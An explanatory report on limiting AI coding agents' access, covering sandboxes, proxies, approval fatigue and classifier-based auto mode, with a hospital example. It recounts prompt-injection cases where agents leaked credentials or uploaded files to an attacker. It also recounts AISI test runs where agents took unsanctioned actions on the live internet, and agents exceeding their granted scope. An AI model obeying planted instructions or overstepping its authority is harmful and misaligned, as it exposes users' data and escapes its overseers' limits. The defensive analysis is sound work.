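A test at Anthropic shows why these limits should not depend on the model. In February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt containing an instruction to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Filters that detect departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the leak, by hiding the credentials or blocking the outgoing request.

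### The sandbox in Claude Code

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. Suppose a developer turns it on and asks the agent to run a project's tests. As Anthropic describes in its documentation, the sandbox then works like this:

1. Claude Code starts the test command inside the sandbox. It can do this without asking the developer, because the limits apply whatever the command does.
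2. The command can change files in the project folder and a temporary folder. The operating system refuses changes anywhere else.
3. The command can read almost any file on the computer.
4. The command has no direct route to the network. It has to go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that compares the requested address with a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, so Claude Code normally asks the developer about each new domain.

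Commands also can't edit some files in the project folder, including Claude Code's settings files. A command that edited those files could give itself more access the next time Claude Code started.

Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Developers therefore click less and have fewer requests to approve carelessly. The figure does not measure how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented.

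By default, a sandboxed command can read far more files than it can write to, and the readable files include ones that hold credentials. Users can block particular files or folders, but Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block. Users can also mask a credential, so that the command sees a placeholder and the proxy inserts the real credential when a request leaves for an approved address. A hijacked command cannot steal a masked credential, but it can still use it at that address.

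The sandbox covers only shell commands, the text instructions the agent gives to the operating system. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and local Model Context Protocol servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. If the hospital built its agent on Claude Code and connected the five tools through such a server, the shell sandbox would limit none of them. To sandbox them, the hospital would have to put the whole agent, including its tool server, inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

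### How Codex differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same mechanisms on Macs and Linux but applies its sandbox automatically in the default permissions mode, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Claude Code users have to turn its sandbox on.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox by default | Off | On |
| Files that commands can change | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
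| Files that commands can read | Almost all | Almost all |
| Network access for commands | Domains the user has allowed | None unless the user allows it |
| Runs directly on Windows | No | Yes |

Codex has the stricter network default, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that a user who turns on network access gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on a proxy that filters addresses. OpenAI filters addresses for its own staff through a company-wide policy that allows expected addresses, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones (OpenAI, 2026).

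The cloud version of Codex handles secrets more strictly. It makes them available while it installs the software a task needs, then removes them before the agent starts work. The agent can therefore use software that required a password to download without having the password itself. By default, the agent also works without internet access.

Codex relies on approvals for tools that act on outside services. It always asks for approval before calling a tool labelled as destructive, but this protection depends on the developer labelling the tool accurately.

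OpenAI took much longer to support Windows. Wiesen rejected AppContainer, the built-in Windows sandbox, because it suits apps whose access needs are known in advance, and an agent's are not. The team's first prototype tried to block network access by changing settings that well-behaved programs follow but any program could ignore. The team then redesigned the sandbox to run commands under separate user accounts. The Windows firewall blocks one of those accounts from the network.

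Cursor, another coding tool, added a sandbox instead of very detailed lists of allowed commands, according to its *Agent Sandboxing*. This is sensible for a developer working on their own code, but it leaves open how much of the accessible material a task needs. The defaults of Claude Code and Codex are a poor match for the minimum necessary standard in particular, because they restrict changes and outgoing traffic but leave reading mostly unrestricted. A hospital would have to reverse that priority for patient data.

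### Misuse through an allowed destination

A network limit usually controls which services an agent can contact but not what the agent does there. Anthropic learned this from an outside researcher's report about Claude Cowork. The sandbox had to allow traffic to Anthropic's servers for the product to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's credential for those servers. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

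Anthropic says that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own credential. It also now treats allowing a domain as granting every function that domain offers, which is a better way to judge how much authority an agent still has inside a sandbox.

That fix would not help when the agent misuses a credential it is supposed to have. In the GitHub attack described earlier, the agent used its user's own token to publish private data, and every request went to GitHub, so a sandbox that allowed access to GitHub would not have blocked any of them. In the PocketOS deletion, a sandbox might have hidden the file with the token if that file was outside the folders the agent needed. But if the agent needed the same hosting service for its work on the test system, a network limit could not have allowed that work while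 blocking the deletion of live data.

A proxy can prevent more if it examines each request. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the agent never has the user's real GitHub token. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), a proxy outside the sandbox checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is pushing code only to the branch chosen for the task, and then adds the real token.

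Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a similar approach for agents that use a web browser. It applies its rules to web requests rather than to the clicks and keystrokes that produce them, because a request has a clearer meaning than a click, whose effect depends on the page. ceLLMate relies on website developers to supply information about what the requests mean, and predicting the right rules from a user's task is still a research problem.

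### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in 2026 with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The agents stayed inside the sandbox, and AISI found no attempt to break out.

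AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by a single agent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

These figures do not predict how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise seem impossible within its intended scope, though agents also overstepped in runs without that mistake. Nobody had told the agents to avoid involving outsiders, and AISI is unsure when they understood that their actions were real.

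Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it. Models got past isolation controls in other evaluations this year, but better isolation would not have helped AISI, because the sandbox was enforcing the limits it was given.

The agents had more network access than they needed. AISI had allowed them onto the internet so that they could download tools, which requires access to only a small number of sites. Restricting the agents to those sites would have prevented some of the actions, but it might not have prevented all of them, because many sites that distribute software also let visitors post messages and contribute code.

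AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations. It now requires a positive reason for giving agents internet access, much as HIPAA requires one for using a whole medical record, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run.

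### The hospital agent in a sandbox

A sandbox would protect the hospital agent's own computer well, but that computer may hold little of value. The agent's main risks are in remote systems. The sandbox could not restrict the agent to patient 4471's chart, because every chart is at the same network address and the agent's credential determines which ones it can open. It also could not let the agent read a medication list while preventing it from changing the list.

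A sandbox would still help. If the hospital runs each task in a fresh container and deletes the container afterwards, any chart extracts in temporary files are deleted too. The agent also can't search the computer for a stray token, so it has a harder time bypassing the service that issues its permissions.

Network limits can also differ by task. For the doctor's summary, the hospital can allow connections to the record system and the model provider but not to the insurers' message service. The agent then can't send the chart to an insurer, even if its messaging tool is still available by mistake. The MRI request needs the message service, so the sandbox won't stop the agent from sending the whole chart instead of the right four sections.

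The hospital could limit the MRI request more precisely by using a proxy that checks each patient number and recipient. The proxy would serve the same purpose as the narrow capabilities and task policies described earlier.

A sandbox also doesn't stop what an agent reads from reaching the model. Anthropic warns that whatever Claude Code reads goes to the model provider with or without one. So the hospital still has to limit how much of the chart the agent reads for the MRI request.

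### The cost of upkeep

In its March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuring, and anything that requires access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The post introduces an alternative, a classifier that reviews actions, but Anthropic's documentation also supports this assessment of sandboxing.

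Docker, the common software for running containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Most database drivers, which connect programs to databases, can't reach even allowed addresses because they don't use the proxy. Anthropic suggests running such commands outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access. It warns against broad exceptions, since exempting every Docker command allows everything Docker can do. An exception also lasts until somebody removes it.

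Organisations have to decide what happens when the sandbox fails. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, commands run without it by default. Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, usually after someone approves. Administrators can turn off both behaviours. A hospital should, even though some tasks will then stop until technical staff fix the configuration.

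Stronger isolation can make an agent less reliable and harder to monitor. Claude Cowork used to become unusable if its virtual machine failed during startup, so Anthropic moved the part that runs the agent outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no substitute for live monitoring. This limitation matters less for the hospital's charts, because the record system can keep its own log of every chart the agent opens.

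The custom parts of a sandbox need the most attention. Anthropic found that the established isolation software held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed in the Cowork leak. A hospital that writes a proxy for its record system should expect to spend much of its testing on that proxy.

The list of allowed addresses also needs regular revision. OpenAI uses its logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks a request or asks for approval, and where its settings need tuning. Frequent blocks get attention because they interrupt people's work. The hospital would also have to search its logs for addresses that no task has used for months and remove them, since leaving them on the list doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

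## Why people grant agents more access than they need

Most excess access, such as an unused address on a sandbox's list of allowed addresses, lasts because it gets in nobody's way. Parkinson and colleagues attribute this persistence to the fact that holders never use most of their excess authority. They cite findings that users and software in several clouds were using only 1% of their permissions and that 99.8% of workflows on GitHub were over-privileged. The original reports are less clear-cut than these figures.

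### Counts of unused permissions

The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which drew on more than 500 risk assessments. More than 60% of the identities it covered, which included both people and software, had used none of their permissions in 90 days. More than half were "super admins" with access to everything. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* gave a figure of 2%, based on 209 million identities in its customers' clouds.

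Microsoft was promoting a product that finds and removes unused permissions, and it measured use rather than need. Permission to restore a backup is needed even if nobody uses it until a disk fails. An agent that picks an administrator's tool for an ordinary job is using a permission it doesn't need. Dormant accounts also lower the average, and the remedy for those is to close them. But even if people and software needed ten times as many permissions as they used, at least 80% of the permissions granted would still be excess.

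*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) examined 447,238 workflows, which are automated jobs such as running tests whenever someone changes a project's code. GitHub gave every workflow a token that could write to the project's repository unless a developer restricted it. Only about 900 workflows, or 0.2%, had any such restriction, and the researchers counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged.

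So the figure measures how many developers left a default setting unchanged. Some of the workflows probably did need write access, because the researchers chose their sample by searching for repositories that GitHub's automation account had changed. GitHub had also only introduced the setting in 2021, the year the researchers were collecting data. GitLab, a rival service, gave workflows no write access to its repositories by default, so developers there got narrower access with no extra effort.

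In February 2023, GitHub (2023) made read-only tokens the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged. Four months later, GitHub (2023) reported that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows write access they didn't need. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of workflows didn't specify their permissions. It treats this as a risk of write access, but in newer repositories such workflows get a read-only token. Many developers evidently accept the default permissions, which is another reason for a hospital to follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice and start its agent with no access.

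### Surveys of companies that run agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most thought restricting an AI system's access was more important than foreseeing every possible attack. Yet only a quarter named defining the agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, making it the least-chosen control. Sixty-two percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

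AsiaAI.FYI's *AI Agent Risks* (2026) describes a survey of 202 technology and security executives at large companies by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Of those surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents had no more permissions than they needed, but only 32.7% had implemented least privilege. Agents had gone beyond their intended scope at 65% of the companies, so at least 59% of the executives reported both confidence and an incident. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because AsiaAI.FYI used AI to draft its summary from a Taiwanese news report.

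Surveys like these are weak evidence of how much access agents have, because respondents may not know the answer and may disagree about what least privilege means. They are better evidence of respondents' priorities. Many security managers seem to accept the principle without doing the work it requires.

### Lessons from Android

The same problem arose earlier with phones. Android originally listed an app's permissions when people installed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, which found that few people paid attention to these screens or understood them. The paper also cites 2010 research showing that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate.

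*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that later Android studies found people's willingness to share something depends on the context. That seems to favour asking at the moment of use, when the context is clear, and Android eventually began doing this for sensitive permissions.

Agents often already ask for permission when they need it. But a coding agent can ask to run hundreds of different commands in a session, whereas a phone app may need to ask for the camera only once. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* adds that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. For example, a request to message an insurer looks the same whatever the agent read beforehand.

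### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Approval fatigue means that people pay less attention to requests when they must approve many of them. The largest set of data on it comes from Claude Code, which originally asked for approval before it ran most commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The figure had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, when Claude presented plans for whole pieces of work, users rejected 39% of them.

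Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, a standing instruction that lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule allowing any command and 43% had one allowing any program written in a language such as Python, which gives nearly the same access because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. It does not specify whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. Either way, about half or more of the people who wrote a rule gave the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

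Anthropic then directly tested people's attention to permission prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

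Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped six that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both.

### How much the Claude Code data prove

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because if 98 of every 100 prompts are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 98. The comparison with plans is suggestive, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different way to write the code. It does show that users will read a proposal and object when they care about its subject.

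The tester experiment is much stronger because the right answer was known. Its main weakness is that the testers worked in a test environment, with no data of their own to lose. Developers probably look harder when a command could delete their own database. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them.

Some of the fall from 17% to 5% could come from differences between testers rather than from fatigue. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Low stakes cannot easily explain the fall, since the stakes were the same throughout.

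Anthropic was also evaluating its own product in the announcement that made auto mode the default, and the results depend on which dangerous commands the study used. Its evidence from real use is weaker still. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. For example, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he leaves auto mode to check each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic).

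### Independent studies of approval

People did considerably better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The experiment's 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of errands and travel. The agent proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

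One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions a model escalated, which included all seven excessive ones. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Excessive actions blocked | Excessive actions approved when the user was asked |
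|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The user's rules, then the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The first group blocked about 60% of the excessive actions, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command. But the conditions were much easier, because participants saw only 18 prompts, each naming the data, recipient or amount involved in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were excessive. Some participants may also have approved an action because they liked the idea of a lounge pass. Together, the two studies suggest that people can judge a few clearly worded requests reasonably well but are poor at spotting a rare danger in a long series.

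The second group's results suggest that using a model only to decide when to ask for approval does not reliably prevent excessive actions. The model escalated every excessive action to people, who approved nearly half of them.

The third group did worst, although writing rules should have given its members more control. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Yan did not establish why. Having rules in place may have made people feel protected, and they reported about as much control as the other groups did. The comparison is also not fully randomized, because Yan recruited extra participants for this group after the initial assignment.

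Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share who read carefully is probably lower.

This inattention sometimes leads to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports fall in both groups). These reports can't show how often careless approval leads to harm, but they do show that it happens outside the laboratory.

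### Interruptions

The most obvious reason people grant broad access is that they want to work without interruption. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that approvals defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something." At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers disliked the prompts so much that one built a substitute for them before auto mode existed. It used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person, according to Vorwerck.

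More approval prompts can make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a person five actions to review with one that sends hundreds. With the second guard, the reviewer is clicking without reading by the three-hundredth approval, even though it nominally provides more oversight.

Anthropic's tester data allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. Suppose a guard asks rarely, so its reviewer stays fresh and catches 17% of the dangerous actions it shows them. Another guard asks about everything, and its tired reviewer catches 5%. If the first guard asks about a share r of all dangerous actions, it does better whenever

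0.17 × r > 0.05, or r > 0.29.

So a guard that picks out 30% of the dangerous actions would do slightly better than one that asks about all of them. The exact threshold depends on a single study, but a selective guard needs little skill to do better when fatigue is this severe. Both arrangements are still poor, since neither reviewer can do better than 17%.

Fatigue can also lead users to grant standing access. If a user clicks "don't ask again" to get rid of a prompt, one hurried approval covers every later command of that type. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise developers of permission systems not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

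### Unclear prompts

Even careful users may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Reading the prompt more slowly would not help, because it doesn't show that code.

The hospital's clerk would be in a similar position if the application showed her the raw call to the chart-reading tool. A better prompt would state the consequence, such as "The agent is about to send four sections of this patient's chart to Lakeside Health." As with requests for just-in-time permissions, the agent should not write this text itself.

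Plain wording doesn't always prevent people from granting unnecessary access either. In Yan's experiment, 35% of people who approved every action individually still let the agent read private messages that the task didn't require, although the prompt made clear what it would do. They may not have been sure what the task needed, or may not have minded.

### Coarse scopes

People often can't grant exactly the access they want to. Programmers write security rules for Claude Code in an instruction file that the agent reads. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used an automated method to estimate that the agent's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and a comparison with human judgments suggested that even this estimate was too high. For instance, permission patterns can't enforce a rule against committing secrets to a repository, because they don't inspect file contents.

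When permission settings don't match what users want to allow, people have to choose between too much access and too many refusals. Before adopting auto mode, staff at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, maintained lists of approved commands by hand, and the system rejected commands that combined several steps. Letting an agent run any code in a programming language removes this work immediately.

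Coarse scopes are a particular problem for read access. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of practitioners were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, yet 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data. Permission to read every chart in a hospital is read-only but exposes extremely sensitive data, so someone who assumes read-only access is safe will grant the access that the minimum necessary standard is meant to restrict.

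### Costs that come before any benefit

Setting narrow permissions takes work at the start, when an agent has not yet proved useful and nobody knows exactly what it needs. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio, quoted by Zorz, says organisations plan to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Once the agent is working, removing any permission might break something. The harm that a narrower permission prevents is also invisible, because it never happens.

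The people who do the work of restricting an agent's access seldom benefit from it. In the hospital, technical staff would spend days dividing charts into sections and the clerk would put up with stalled tasks, while the patients whose records stay closed would benefit without knowing it. A manager who judges the project by how many MRI requests it completes has good reason to grant the agent access to everything. HIPAA's penalties give the hospital some reason to restrict access anyway, provided that someone there has the job of reviewing what the agent can access.

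Broad access may be a sensible choice for a programmer working on code that is easy to restore. It is much less sensible when the data belong to other people, as in a hospital, because the person granting access saves time while others bear the risk.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's response was to take most of these decisions away from the user. Auto mode works roughly as follows:

1. Some actions go ahead without review. They include reading and searching files, editing files inside the project folder, and anything the user's narrow allow-rules cover. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
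2. The classifier reviews everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

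The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so those explanations can't sway its decisions and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it directly. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

Anthropic published error rates in March. On 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the quick first answer wrongly blocked 8.5% of benign actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the full process missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only overeager actions that somebody noticed, and unnoticed ones might be harder to catch.

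In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's history. The classifier has to determine what the request covers, which is much the same as determining what a task needs. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automated checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches. As its title states, these checks improve when the scope of the user's authorization is explicit.

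Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% in tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models rather than auto mode.

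### Whether a classifier meets a minimum necessary rule

A classifier limits what an agent does with its access but leaves the access in place. Suppose the hospital's agent has a token that opens every chart, and a classifier reviews its calls. The classifier may well block a call for the wrong patient. But the token still opens every chart if it leaks, if a staff member bypasses the checks, or if the classifier makes a mistake.

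The best reply is that a filter the agent cannot get around does reduce its authority, because authority means everything the agent can cause to happen. Progent also does its checking outside the agent and can limit an agent that holds a broad credential. But Progent applies fixed rules, so a forbidden call fails every time, while a classifier blocks it only with some probability.

Retries make a classifier's misses more serious. If a classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt were independent, an agent that made three attempts would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that recognises a danger once will probably recognise it again, but an agent that varies its approach after each refusal could still find a version that passes.

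Auto mode also has the weakest controls on reading, which is the minimum necessary standard's main concern. The agent can read files without the classifier's review, so if a hospital stored chart extracts as files, auto mode would not limit how many the agent read. If the agent read charts through an outside tool, the classifier would review each call and could compare the patient's number with the clerk's request. It could not tell which notes were relevant to the MRI, because it never sees the chart. Anthropic has since added rules on where the agent may access and share confidential information, which should help more with disclosures than with unnecessary reading.

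A classifier that looks for consent can also fail here, because the user may be the one asking for too much. *Ajar* (2026), a study of the privileges that agent defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every tested call when the user's own message asked for it. If a hurried clerk tells the agent to send the insurer the entire chart, the classifier may take that as permission, even though HIPAA restricts the clerk as well as the agent. The hospital could address this by adding its own rule to the list of actions that Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve.

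When an agent is the one granting access, a classifier can sometimes stop excess permissions before they are granted. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier detected the mismatch.

The objection that a filter leaves the agent's authority unchanged applies equally to human approval. A clerk who has to approve every call is also a filter on top of a broad token, and a worse one by Anthropic's figures. This matters particularly for hospitals because the configuration for HIPAA customers still starts with manual approval, although auto mode had become the starting mode on every plan by November, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval is the cautious choice for a few high-stakes actions, but for a long series of routine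 ones it relies on attention that people have repeatedly failed to sustain.

A hospital would do better to narrow the access first and then use both filters sparingly. Gusto similarly sends its agents' outside tool calls through a proxy with tightly limited permissions before auto mode evaluates them. If the hospital handles 20 MRI requests a day and each takes four tool calls, approving every call would mean 80 prompts a day. If the permissions already restrict the agent to one patient, the sections in the protocol and the right insurer, the clerk needs to see only the finished message for each MRI request and any insurer request outside the protocol. The hospital should set a firm "never" for whole charts in payment tasks, since Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that their own "ask" rules sent back to them.
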